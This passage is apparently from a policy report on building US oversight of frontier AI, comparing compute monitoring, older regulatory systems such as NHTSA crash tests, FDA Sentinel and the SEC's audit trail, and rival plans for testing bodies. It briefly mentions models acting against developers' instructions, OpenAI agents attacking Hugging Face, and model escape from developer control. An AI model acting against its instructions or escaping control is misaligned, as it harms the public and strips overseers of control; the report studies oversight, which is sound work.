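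The second problem is that developers now get more of a model's ability from compute used after initial training. California's law partly deals with this by counting later training, including reinforcement learning, towards its 10^26 threshold. But later training is harder to detect, because in reinforcement learning a model spends much of its time producing attempts at tasks, and the power readings from this can resemble those from ordinary service to customers.

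Compute used to run a finished model is even harder to monitor. A model performs roughly two operations per active parameter for each token. An attack that used 100 million tokens from Heron 3, the invented model with 500 billion active parameters, would take about 10^20 operations. That is a millionth of the 10^26 threshold, or less than three days' work for one chip in the table, which is too little for any compute monitor to pick out. Monitoring could still reveal very large deployments, such as a company using tens of thousands of chips for automated AI research. To detect individual misuse, the agency would have to rely on the developer's own monitoring and on incident reports.

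Monitoring also exposes information about customers. Even without reading anyone's data, a cloud company's records could show that a firm had begun a major training run, and so roughly when it might launch a product. Foreign customers might move to providers outside the scheme. Nvidia's tool also creates a conflict of interest because it sends information about customers' machines to the company that sells them. CSET recommends that an independent organisation certified by the government run the servers for location checks, which would remove that conflict.

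Heim and colleagues would limit the loss of privacy by covering only the largest users and leaving detailed records with the provider unless an investigation required them. The agency could, for instance, ask for reports only on customers with enough chips to perform 10^25 operations in 90 days (about 3,200 H100s). Providers would report each customer's name, number of chips and hours used. The agency would receive no reports on a hospital or start-up renting a few hundred chips.

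## What happened when other regulators built such systems?

Most of the AI oversight systems described so far are plans or only a few years old. Five older projects show how long such systems take to build, what they cost and how they fail. Two of them test products, two collect records, and one detects nuclear explosions.

### Wind tunnels before aviation rules

By 1914 the United States had fallen behind Europe in aircraft design, and the war made this a military problem. In March 1915 Congress created the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA) through a clause in a naval spending law. NACA had $5,000 a year, unpaid members and no power over manufacturers. Five years later it opened a laboratory at Langley Field, Virginia, with one small wind tunnel.

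The first tunnel was of limited use because air flows differently around a small model than around a full-sized wing. Engineers compare the two flows with the Reynolds number,

Re = *ρVL*/*μ*,

where *ρ* is the density of the air, *V* its speed, *L* the length of the wing from front to back and *μ* the air's viscosity. A model at one-twentieth scale, tested at the same speed, has a twentieth of the aircraft's Reynolds number. NACA's solution was to put a tunnel inside a steel tank and raise the pressure to 20 atmospheres. This made the air 20 times denser but hardly changed its viscosity, so the model's Reynolds number matched the aircraft's. The new tunnel was working by 1923, eight years after the mandate.

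Manufacturers used NACA's results because they led to better aircraft. In 1933 NACA published tests of 78 related wing shapes, and Douglas used a shape from that family on the DC-3 airliner. NACA also developed an engine cover that raised a test aircraft's top speed from 118 to 137 miles per hour. Its full-scale wind tunnel, which could hold a whole aircraft, opened in 1931 and cost a little under $1 million. Congress did not regulate civil aviation until 1926, and it gave that job to the Commerce Department.

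NACA had measurement problems much like those in AI testing. In the 1920s, laboratories in several countries tested the same British airship models in wind tunnels and got very different drag figures. Engineers traced much of the disagreement to turbulence, which varied between tunnels and was high in NACA's pressurised one. NACA had to correct its results and later built tunnels with less turbulence.

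NACA's worst failure was neglecting the jet engine. Germany flew a jet aircraft in 1939, and the first American one, flown in 1942, used engines based on a British design. NACA had spent the 1930s improving propeller aircraft, which its military and industrial customers were asking about.

### Crash tests with published results

A 1966 law let the federal government set safety standards for cars, and a 1972 law required it to tell buyers how well different cars protect people in a crash. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) did not begin its public crash tests until 1979.

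The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) buys cars from dealers, so manufacturers cannot send it specially prepared ones. Contractors crash each car into a barrier with instrumented dummies inside. The original test was at 35 miles per hour, compared with 30 for the legal standard. The faster crash involved 36% more energy ((35/30)² ≈ 1.36), so two cars that met the standard could perform very differently in NHTSA's test. NHTSA published the results and introduced star ratings for 1994 models. It spent less than $10 million a year on the programme in the mid-2000s.

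NHTSA also checked the ratings against real crashes. In 1994 it reported that when two cars of similar weight collided head-on, the driver of the car with the good score was 20% to 25% less likely to die than the driver of the one with the poor score.

But the test became too easy. The Government Accountability Office warned in 2005 that nearly all cars were getting four or five stars, so the ratings did little to help buyers compare cars and gave manufacturers little reason to improve. NHTSA introduced tougher ratings starting with 2011 models.

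Manufacturers also designed cars for particular tests. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, introduced a test that crashed only the front corner on the driver's side. Only 3 of the first 11 cars earned a good or acceptable rating. Manufacturers then strengthened that corner. In 2016 the institute ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings, and only one did equally well. Unlike Volkswagen, the manufacturers had not hidden anything, but buyers would have assumed the rating covered more of the car than it did.

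### Sentinel and records that stay where they are

In 2004 the drug company Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx, which millions of people had taken, because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had relied heavily on doctors and patients to report problems after a drug went on sale. A 2007 law required it to search medical records actively and to have data on at least 100 million people by 2012, a target the FDA says it exceeded. The full system, called Sentinel, started in February 2016 after a pilot, according to the FDA.

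Sentinel needs this many people because serious side effects can be rare. If one person in 1,000 takes a drug, records on 100 million people include 100,000 users. An injury that affects one user in 10,000 would produce only about ten cases.

In the FDA's Sentinel System, partner institutions hold the records, not the FDA. *FDA Expands Big Data Use with Sentinel System*, from National Law Review, reports 18 partners, including the insurer Aetna. Each converts a copy of its data into a common format. When the FDA has a question, an operating centre led by Harvard Pilgrim Health Care Institute writes a program and sends it to the partners. They run it behind their own firewalls and return mostly totals, which the centre combines. The FDA's 2014 contract for this work was worth up to about $150 million over five years.

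Sentinel proved useful before it was complete. After the blood thinner dabigatran went on sale in 2010, the FDA received many reports of serious bleeding. In 2012, Sentinel's pilot found that new users of dabigatran did not bleed more often than new users of warfarin, an older drug. Doctors already knew warfarin's risks and were less likely to report them. But this quick comparison adjusted little for differences between the patients. In 2014, a more careful FDA study of Medicare patients found fewer strokes and deaths with dabigatran than with warfarin, but more major bleeding in the stomach and intestines.

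By its own account, the Sentinel Initiative has supported more than 250 FDA analyses since the pilot. Its main weakness is that the data often lack a laboratory result or a cause of death, because insurers keep records to pay bills. A patient's record may also end when they change insurer.

### The Consolidated Audit Trail

On 6 May 2010, the "flash crash" temporarily erased nearly $1 trillion from the value of US shares within minutes. Investigators had to combine records from many exchanges and brokers, and took almost five months to publish their main findings. In 2012, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the markets, adopted a rule requiring the exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator, to build one central record of every order.

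This record is the Consolidated Audit Trail, or CAT. Each firm that handles an order reports what it did, and the system links these reports into a chain from the order's placement to its completion or cancellation. Regulators can therefore see when a trader placed orders and then cancelled them, which may be evidence of market manipulation. CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool* reports that the SEC has cited CAT data in prosecuting an alleged $47 million front-running scheme (trading ahead of someone else's order).

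The exchanges filed their plan in 2015, and the SEC approved it in 2016. The exchanges dismissed their first contractor in 2019 and replaced it with a FINRA subsidiary. The CAT began operating in 2020, but the exchanges did not declare it complete until July 2024, 12 years after the SEC adopted the rule.

The SEC's Consolidated Audit Trail cost far more than the agency forecast in 2016, according to the federal appeals court opinion in *American Securities Association v. U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission* (Brasher, 2025). The SEC expected the system to cost at most $65 million to build and $55 million a year to run. By the end of 2022, the exchanges had spent $518 million, eight times the top estimate, and the system was still unfinished. Annual running costs approached $200 million in 2023.

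Higher trading volume explains much of the increase in running costs. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) puts the planned volume at 14.6 trillion records a year and the 2024 volume at 154 trillion events, more than ten times as many. On the 2016 figures, processing a million records would have cost about $3.80. Dividing the 2025 budget of $248 million by the 2024 volume gives about $1.60, so each record cost less to process than planned. The 2026 budget, after cuts, was about $156 million.

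The exchanges and brokers also fought over who should pay. The exchanges had votes on the committee that ran the CAT, while brokers could only advise. In 2023 the SEC approved a funding scheme that let the exchanges pass their entire share of the costs to the brokers. The appeals court struck it down in July 2025 because the SEC had not justified letting them do so or updated its cost analysis. The court did not rule on whether the CAT itself was lawful, which is at issue in a separate case in Texas. Opponents challenged the SEC's revised funding model in March 2026.

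The other dispute was over privacy, because the original plan would have stored investors' names, addresses, birth dates and social security numbers in one place. The SEC dropped the most sensitive items in 2020 and the remaining details in 2025 and 2026. A regulator who needs to know who placed an order now has to ask the broker, often through a request system that dates from the 1980s.

On 20 November 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed to take direct control of the CAT and pay for it with money from Congress. National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* reports that the SEC thinks dividing control among 29 owners made the system hard to administer. Firms would still report largely the same data. The public can comment until 25 January 2027, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026).

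### A nuclear-test network without a treaty in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions. It opened for signature in September 1996, after more than 2,000 tests in five decades. Its monitoring network detects shock waves in the ground, sound in the oceans, very low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. Stations send their data to Vienna, where a secretariat, the CTBTO, processes them. Member governments learn the place, time and size of a suspected explosion within hours.

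The network has detected all six of North Korea's declared tests, including the first in 2006, when many stations were not yet in place. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 293 of the planned 321 stations as certified at the end of 2025, almost 29 years after the secretariat started work. Some equipment is past its useful life, and member governments have frozen the budget in cash terms. CTBTO (2026) puts that budget at about $130 million a year, which is less than the CAT's 2026 budget.

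The nuclear test ban treaty cannot take effect until nine more countries ratify it, including the United States, China and Russia. Russia had ratified it but withdrew its ratification in 2023, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). No government can demand an on-site inspection until the treaty takes effect.

A dispute in February 2026 showed why inspections matter. The United States accused China of a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020, which China denied. The CTBTO's monitoring network had recorded two tiny tremors in the area, 12 seconds apart. Floyd (2026), the CTBTO's head, said the network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb. The tremors were far smaller, and he said the data could not establish their cause, as NTD's *US Releases New Details on Alleged 2020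 Chinese Nuclear Test* reported. A prompt inspection might have settled the matter.

Governments can also withhold data. In August 2019, after a deadly explosion at a weapons site in Russia, several of the country's radiation-monitoring stations stopped transmitting. The operators blamed communication problems, while a deputy foreign minister said that sharing the data was voluntary.

### Build times and costs

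| System and operator | What started it | Time from mandate to full operation | Cost | Main result | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind tunnels (NACA) | The US lag in aviation; 1915 law | 5 years to the first tunnel, 8 to the pressurised one | Just under $1m for the full-scale tunnel | Better wings and engine covers | Neglected the jet engine |
| Crash tests (NHTSA) | 1972 law on information for buyers | 7 years | Under $10m a year in the mid-2000s | Cars with good scores protected drivers better | Nearly every car scored well |
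| Sentinel (FDA, with Harvard Pilgrim) | Vioxx; 2007 law | 8 years and 5 months | Up to about $30m a year from 2014 | Checked an apparent bleeding risk | Billing records leave gaps |
| Consolidated Audit Trail (exchanges, with a FINRA subsidiary) | 2010 flash crash; 2012 rule | 12 years | $518m by the end of 2022; $156m budget for 2026 | Evidence of market abuse | Cost, privacy and funding disputes |
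| Nuclear-test network (CTBTO) | 1996 treaty | Incomplete after 30 years | About $130m a year | Detected all of North Korea's declared tests | No power to inspect |

The costs in the table aren't adjusted for inflation and cover different things, so they give only a sense of scale. The build times are easier to compare. If a new AI agency got its mandate in January 2027 and took eight years to build its infrastructure, it would finish in 2035. By comparison, AI systems went from solving almost none of FrontierMath's hardest problems to solving almost all of them in 14 months.

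An AI agency should be able to build some of its equipment faster than the older projects did, since it can rent computers and adapt existing software. The British institute, founded in late 2023, released its testing software by May 2024. Agreements between many organisations, common data formats and security, among other things, slowed the older projects and will probably slow the agency too. But Sentinel, the CAT and the nuclear-test network all did useful work before they were complete, so an AI agency should plan for each part to work before the rest is finished.

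The CAT also shows that early cost estimates can be far too low. If the set-up cost of the secure testing centre that the Federation of American Scientists proposes also grew eightfold, it would rise from $155–275 million to $1.2–2.2 billion. One case does not make such an overrun likely, but the CAT's designers underestimated the volume of data, and the secure centre depends on security methods that nobody has yet developed. The agency should revise its estimate as it learns more, which the SEC declined to do for the CAT.

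### Should records be central or distributed?

The choice depends on whether officials must link events at different companies to answer a question. Sentinel can usually count drug users and injuries at each insurer and add up the totals. The SEC often needs to follow one order through several firms, and it can't do that with separate totals from each firm.

Most routine questions about AI use resemble the ones Sentinel answers, and monthly totals from each developer would be enough to answer them. A central store of conversations would hold far more intimate material than the CAT did, and the SEC eventually removed investors' identities even from the CAT. AI use could also outgrow any forecast, as trading volume did. With distributed queries, most of the data would stay with companies that already pay to store it.

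Totals would not reveal a person who split the design of a weapon among three companies' chatbots, or an attack using agents from two developers. To investigate these cases, the agency needs a way to link particular records. The CAT now works somewhat like this, since regulators start with an anonymous chain of orders and ask a broker for the customer's name only when they need it.

Sentinel also benefits from the standard billing codes that insurers use to record treatments. These codes change slowly and are checked regularly because money depends on them. AI developers have no common code for "the agent ignored an instruction", and a new product can fail in ways that no existing code describes. The agency would need a short list of stable facts, such as the model version, the tool used and whether anyone had authorised the action. It should have developers keep samples of the underlying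 records so that they can recount old cases when a definition changes.

### Should the facility or the legal power come first?

NACA was useful for decades with no legal power because manufacturers wanted its results and could not afford their own wind tunnels. AI developers have much more computing power than any government testing body, so an AI testing facility has less to offer them. It can still attract them with classified knowledge and an independent check that customers trust, but a developer that expects a bad result has little reason to use it. The Russian stations show that voluntary access is unreliable in such cases.

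The CAT had legal force from the start, but the rule came before anyone knew how to build the system or what it would cost. Changes then needed formal exemptions and amendments, and the first funding model to win approval after 2016 took five attempts. This problem would be worse for AI, because a law that named a particular benchmark and pass mark could be out of date before the agency had hired its staff.

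The nuclear-test network could settle on its equipment in the 1990s because explosions still produce the same kinds of waves and particles. AI has no such fixed signal, since a model built to write software may also turn out to be good at hacking or manipulation, and researchers still disagree about how to measure each ability. The legislature should therefore grant the powers that any test would need, such as access to models, preservation of logs and the right to follow up a suspicious result. Without the power to follow up, the agency would be in Floyd's position, with a worrying signal and no way to investigate it. Meanwhile, the agency can start testing under voluntary agreements and choose its methods as it learns.

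### Should the results be public?

Crash ratings work partly because a safer car protects the person who buys it. This is less true of AI, because the victims of a cyberattack are usually not the customers who chose the model. Some customers might prefer a model with a high hacking score. Public ratings would suit qualities that buyers want, such as whether an agent obeys its limits or protects confidential data, but they would do less to reduce catastrophic risks.

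Publishing also lets outsiders find mistakes. NACA and foreign laboratories traced their disagreement to turbulence by comparing results from the same models, and the test-ban network sends its data to every member government. AI measurement is unsettled enough to need similar scrutiny. The agency should publish its methods and scores where it safely can, and send dangerous details to other cleared laboratories that can repeat the test. Held-out tasks should stay secret so that developers can't prepare for them specifically, as car manufacturers did when they strengthened the one corner they knew the institute would hit.

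A crash rating can stay valid for years if the car's design stays the same, but an AI rating should expire when the model, its safeguards or its tools change substantially. Such changes can happen within weeks, so the agency should publish quick provisional results first and the full report later. The FDA's two findings on dabigatran are a fair model, because the quick finding was useful at the time and the more careful one later corrected it.

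## Who should run it: a government agency, an industry-funded body or independent testers?

The rival American plans differ most over who should have the power to stop a model's release, which need not be the body that tests it. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* reported in July 2026 that the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release, but disagreed over whether the government should have the final say. Members of Congress, lawyers and researchers also have their own plans.

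### A federal agency that can block releases

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft, which the economy needs but which can kill many people if badly designed or operated. He wants the United States to regulate the models much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates planes. Models above a compute threshold would have to undergo tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if it judged the risk unacceptable. The testers could be government staff or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

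The best argument for this plan is that companies are most tempted to ignore a finding with no legal force when it matters most. A company about to launch its best model loses money with every day of delay and may lose its lead to a rival.

David Sacks, who used to advise President Trump on AI, calls any such agency "a DMV for AI", after the state motor vehicle offices that Americans associate with long queues. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports his two objections: models would wait in line for approval, and China would not accept the same constraints. Enough review teams would largely solve the first problem. The second concerns America's lead over China, which the Institute for Progress puts at about eight months. A fixed 30-day review would use up about an eighth of that. The loss would not grow with each new model, because developers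 can train the next one while the agency tests the last. But a review with no time limit could use up the whole lead.

The agency could also misuse its power, for example by delaying a company that had annoyed the White House. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) suggests several safeguards. The agency might have to ask a court for each order. It might be allowed to act only on listed violations, such as a missing report, an unqualified evaluator or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk, and not on its own opinion of the danger. It would also have to treat equally capable models alike.

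Aviation is a less reassuring model than it sounds, because the FAA lets manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work. An agency's power to block a product is of little use if the agency relies on the manufacturer to explain it. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, investigators found that FAA officials had not properly understood the flight-control software involved.

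### How FINRA and the electric grid's regulator work

The main alternative to an agency is a self-regulatory organisation (SRO) like FINRA, which regulates securities brokers. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) lists FINRA's main tasks as writing rules, watching markets for manipulation, licensing professionals and resolving disputes. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) does a similar job for the electric grid.

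| | FINRA | NERC |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) |
| Who must obey | Brokers that deal with the public | Owners, operators and users of the main grid |
| Who approves rules | The SEC, which can also rewrite them | FERC, which can send a rule back or order a new one on a given subject |
| Who checks compliance | FINRA's own examiners | Mostly regional bodies, under NERC |
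| Appeals | An appeals council inside FINRA, then the SEC, then a federal court | NERC, then FERC, then a federal court |

NERC's standards were originally voluntary. After a blackout in August 2003 cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, Congress made such standards compulsory in 2005.

A later case shows how much an SRO's speed can depend on its supervisor. In April 2013, attackers fired rifles at a substation near San Jose, California, and disabled 17 transformers. Almost 11 months later, NERC still had no compulsory standard for protecting substations from physical attack. FERC then ordered it to propose one within 90 days, and NERC did so in 77. FERC approved the standard that November but told NERC to change some of its wording.

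### Three versions of a FINRA for AI

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a self-regulatory organization (SRO) for AI in July 2026. His *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposes that industry provide most of the money and the federal government oversee the work. The body would set benchmarks to determine which models count as frontier models, and apply them to open and closed models from any country. At first, developers could volunteer models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers. Hassabis told Axios, in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, that he wanted a board with an independent majority and hoped to have the body running before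 the end of the year.

His own company, Google, asks for less in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), which calls the body a frontier AI regulatory organisation, or FARO. At first, professional auditors would check once a year whether each developer had followed its own published safety framework. The developer could correct problems before the auditors finished their report, which would go to the FARO in confidence. Audits against common technical standards would begin once the FARO had adopted some. Until then, a developer with a lax framework could pass by following it.

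The third version has some support inside the government. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a plan for an AI body under the SEC, and that the White House chief of staff was reviewing it in July. Sacks also thought an SRO would be better than direct federal regulation.

An SRO could pay market salaries and draw on experts who understand the newest models, which is hard for a government agency. Critics reply that it would go easy on the companies that fund it, and FINRA's record gives them some evidence. FINRA's former head of enforcement, Brad Bennett, said its fines were too low and that some large brokers found it cheaper to pay them than to comply. In a year when FINRA gave no broker its new "restricted" label, SLCG, a consulting firm that advises securities lawyers, identified at least 13 that it thought deserved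 it.

An industry-funded body would find it harder to punish its members in AI than in finance. FINRA oversees around 3,000 brokerage firms, so it can punish one without losing much of its income or expertise. An AI body would have only a few large members, and it would need their engineers to help write its rules.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who now runs a safety research group, told Kahn's readers that he understood the case for starting with voluntary reviews but wanted a precise plan for making them compulsory. Hassabis doesn't say when reviews would become compulsory or who would decide that the tests were reliable enough. If all the members had to agree, any one of them could delay the change by asking for more proof.

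The SEC's approval process would also be too slow for AI tests. Hassabis wants to update the tests perhaps every quarter, while the SEC can take up to 240 days to decide on a disputed FINRA rule. The supervisor would therefore have to approve a general procedure for choosing tests and let the SRO replace individual tasks without seeking approval each time.

### Mark Thomas's design

Thomas thinks careful design can answer most of the criticism of SROs, and his plan is much more detailed than Hassabis' or Google's.

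- Membership: the rules would bind anyone with a model trained on at least 10^26 FLOP. The government supervisor would control this threshold, because existing members would want one that suited them. Foreign developers would have to obey the rules but could not vote.
- Board: independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three, compared with 12 to 10 on FINRA's board. Members would jointly elect the industry governors, so that no company had a seat of its own.
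- Rules: the SRO's technical staff would write them, and none could take effect without the supervisor's approval. The supervisor could ask for a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and impose its own if the SRO's answer was inadequate.
- Examinations: a separate enforcement staff would check how developers select data, train models and monitor them after release. Models would have to pass safety tests even if only the developer's own employees used them.
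- Appeals: the staff would try to settle most disputes by agreeing on a remedy. A company could appeal a formal decision to the board, then to the supervisor and then to a federal court.

The supervisor's power to set a deadline is modeled on FERC's, and its power to write the rule itself is modeled on the SEC's. Together, these powers prevent a reluctant industry from using its best tactic, which is to write one weak set of rules and then stop.

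Thomas would make part of CAISI the supervisor. The staff who test models before release would leave NIST but stay in the Commerce Department, while NIST would keep the work on standards and foreign models. He considers the SEC a poor choice despite its long experience with SROs, because it lacks the technical skill and security clearances to judge cyber or biological threats.

Thomas's method for choosing independent governors is less convincing. A candidate would need majority support from both the industry governors and the independent ones. Thomas wants governors whom industry respects, but this rule would also let industry reject anyone who seemed likely to be strict. It would be safer to have the independent governors and the supervisor approve candidates.

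Thomas also expects members to demand strict enforcement against their rivals. That may happen in an industry with many firms. But if there are only a few, each knows it could be examined next, so they may all prefer a lenient regulator.

The courts may limit how quickly an AI SRO can act. In November 2024, a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling the firm Alpine Securities until the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private body probably cannot take such a step alone. An AI SRO that tried to block a dangerous model just before its launch could face the same objection. The supervisor should therefore hold the emergency powers. Thomas comes close to this by leaving suspensions after release to the supervisor.

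A compulsory self-regulatory organization (SRO) needs a new law. Thomas suggests that, until one passes, the president use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers and protect it from antitrust claims. Federal agencies could then refuse to buy models from companies that didn't follow the agreement's standards.

### CAISI or the NSA as the reviewer

The OpenAI blueprint that Khan criticised would build on the existing testing centre, CAISI. It would first give the centre a permanent legal basis, more money, faster hiring and access to classified computers, and only then require the most capable models to go through CAISI's reviews. CAISI would also certify private assessors to examine developers periodically, including their progress towards AI that improves itself and their use of unreleased models.

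Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI's reviews could not stop a release, but developers would have to publish the findings and explain what they did about them. This requirement is a stronger safeguard than it first appears, because officials could not block these disclosures as easily as they stopped CAISI from publishing its own assessments. The blueprint would also bar federal agencies from using unevaluated frontier models, which would penalize developers for avoiding a review but not for doing badly in one.

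OpenAI may since have moved closer to accepting a veto. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) said in September that the company wanted mandatory national rules. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* lists "pre-deployment evaluation gates" among OpenAI's requests. These could mean that a model has to pass an evaluation before release, or only that someone has to test it.

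The American AI Security Act would give the National Security Agency (NSA) the main role. Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler introduced it in the House on 10 November 2026. MeriTalk reports that developers would have to let the NSA examine a covered model before its first release and after any substantial modification. The NSA would look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and the developer would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead with the release.

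Gottheimer argues that private testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. He is right about classified threats. But as MeriTalk describes them, the reviews would not cover models that act against their developers' instructions, which is roughly what happened in several of the attacks in the summer of 2026.

The NSA also has a conflict of interest because it breaks into foreign computer networks as well as protecting American ones. For years it hid a flaw in Microsoft Windows that it used for spying. Its tool for exploiting the flaw then leaked, and in 2017 criminals and foreign governments used it in attacks around the world. The NSA might see a model's hacking ability as something to use, not only something to fix. Congress could reduce the problem by limiting the NSA to the classified tests and leaving the recommendations to another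 agency.

The longer reviews would need more people. If the NSA did 40 reviews a year and always used the extension, an average of about 6.6 reviews would be under way at once (40 × 60 ÷ 365). Keeping the chance of a shortage below 5% would take about 11 teams, compared with six for 30-day reviews. With fewer teams, more models would reach the public without a complete review.

### Registered private evaluators

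Anthropic's draft federal bill would leave most of the testing to private organisations. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each large developer and its models. The evaluators would have 72 hours to tell the department about any imminent risk in the categories the bill covers.

The bill would make it much harder to stop a release than Amodei's essay suggests. The department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other federal agency could suspend it. The model would have to pose a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. That risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Automated AI research,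 the fourth danger in the essay, would not be grounds for a halt.

An aircraft manufacturer has to satisfy the FAA that its plane is safe before it can carry passengers. Under this bill, the government would have to satisfy a judge that a model was dangerous, using evidence that mostly belongs to the developer. A judge is good protection against political favouritism. But early tests are uncertain, as a few attempts on a cyber range show, and they may seldom prove that a disaster is likely soon. A better rule would let the judge order a short delay on weaker evidence so the evaluators could finish their work.

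Private evaluators bring skills that the government lacks, and several can work at the same time. But developers might choose the most lenient ones, a practice Anthropic calls "evaluator shopping". Its June framework suggests that an agency rate evaluators on how rigorously they reason in public and, in important cases, assign the best ones to developers at random. Random assignment is the stronger remedy because an evaluator would no longer need to please a developer to get its next job. The framework would also let evaluators publish criticism freely, as long as they kept trade secrets and security information confidential.

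In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) prefers a network of independent institutes at universities and non-profits. She objects to reviews by intelligence agencies because they would focus on national security and neglect privacy, bias and false information. She also thinks CAISI is too close to industry. The institutes would have their own computing power and stable funding, test models before and after release, and publish their methods and results. They could also repeat one another's work, which would expose mistakes that a single official tester might miss.

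The institutes would depend on the companies for access unless a law required the companies to grant it, and METR's experience shows how much companies can withhold. They would also need staff with security clearances for some tests. Most AI talent works elsewhere. Hatheway reports that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight to private companies. The institutes would therefore work best as a check on an official tester, with their own legal right to examine the same models.

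### Dividing the work into three

Nguyen and colleagues think the choice between an agency and an SRO matters less than keeping three functions separate. They compare an industry-funded evaluator with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which collected fees from the companies whose products they rated.

- Safety specifications define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Only money from outside the industry should pay for this work. Nguyen and colleagues don't name a body to do it, but NIST or an independent group with similar skills would fit.
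- Shared testing infrastructure is the equipment and software that every evaluator uses. AI companies would pay for it through an engineering body such as MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks.
- Evaluation is the testing itself. Institutions with a record of public-interest work would do it, for example RAND for national security together with the Center for Democracy & Technology for civil rights.

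A small group inside the intelligence services, with security clearances, would brief the evaluators on current threats but would not write the tests. The evaluators would publish unclassified ratings, give confidential findings to the developer and keep dangerous details classified. Each company would promise both money and access in a single multi-year agreement, so that it could not quietly withdraw either.

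Separating the functions would make the conflicts of interest easier to see, but companies that controlled the shared tools could still change a result without changing the definition of "safe", because scores depend heavily on the harness. Whoever holds the specifications should also approve the reference harness and decide when evaluators must use a stronger one.

The plan also doesn't specify who could stop a release, but it could be combined with most of the other plans. For instance, Commerce could act on the evaluators' findings, or an SRO could make release conditional on them.

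### The case against a new body

Existing regulators already oversee many uses of AI. The Food and Drug Administration reviews AI software in medical devices, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration investigates crashes involving self-driving cars. These agencies know their industries and have legal powers. Google thinks that existing law, with some amendments, can handle most everyday uses of AI, and that a new regulator for those uses would duplicate or contradict that law.

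Google does not extend this argument to frontier models, for which it wants the FARO. A car regulator would have no reason to test whether a model can attack a bank, and if every regulator tested the same model, they would repeat much of each other's work. One specialist tester could test the model once and share the results with all of them.

Critics also distrust Google's choice of which harms the new body would cover. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI governance plan draws the boundaries of what counts as harm* argues that the company is helping to define which problems count as AI problems. If the new body covers only weapons and cyberattacks, harms such as discrimination stay with regulators that may not be able to examine the model behind them.

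Scott Wallsten, who heads the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank, raises a more fundamental objection. In *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (2026), he argues that governments are building institutions before they understand the problem. He finds at least four meanings of "AI safety" in use, from research on how to give AI the right goals to the design of regulators. He proposes spending roughly $12 million a year on about 14 scholars, who would study how companies and countries compete, whether safety frameworks change what companies do, and, after an incident, what went wrong. An endowment that the donor could not take back would protect the scholars from political pressure.

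Wallsten wants to follow the example of RAND's early work on nuclear strategy, which produced ideas such as deterrence and second-strike capability. That work took about 15 years, and AI policymakers may not have that long. The scholars would also have no access to models, because Wallsten thinks their questions don't require it. They could study why companies hide incidents, but not whether next month's model can break into a company's network. Their research would usefully add to testing, but it would cost more each year than Congress now gives the federal testing centre.

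### Where the plans stood in December 2026

The FRONTIER Act is the main House bill on frontier models. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in June 2026, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists 11 co-sponsors from both parties. The bill would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. It would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk". This emergency power is broader than the one in Anthropic's draft because it covers unreleased models and does not require a court order.

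After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam asked for rules on containing models and for a September committee session to amend the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-author, is now rewriting it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that her version would override only weaker state laws, widen incident reporting and require audits of AI that helps to build new AI. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

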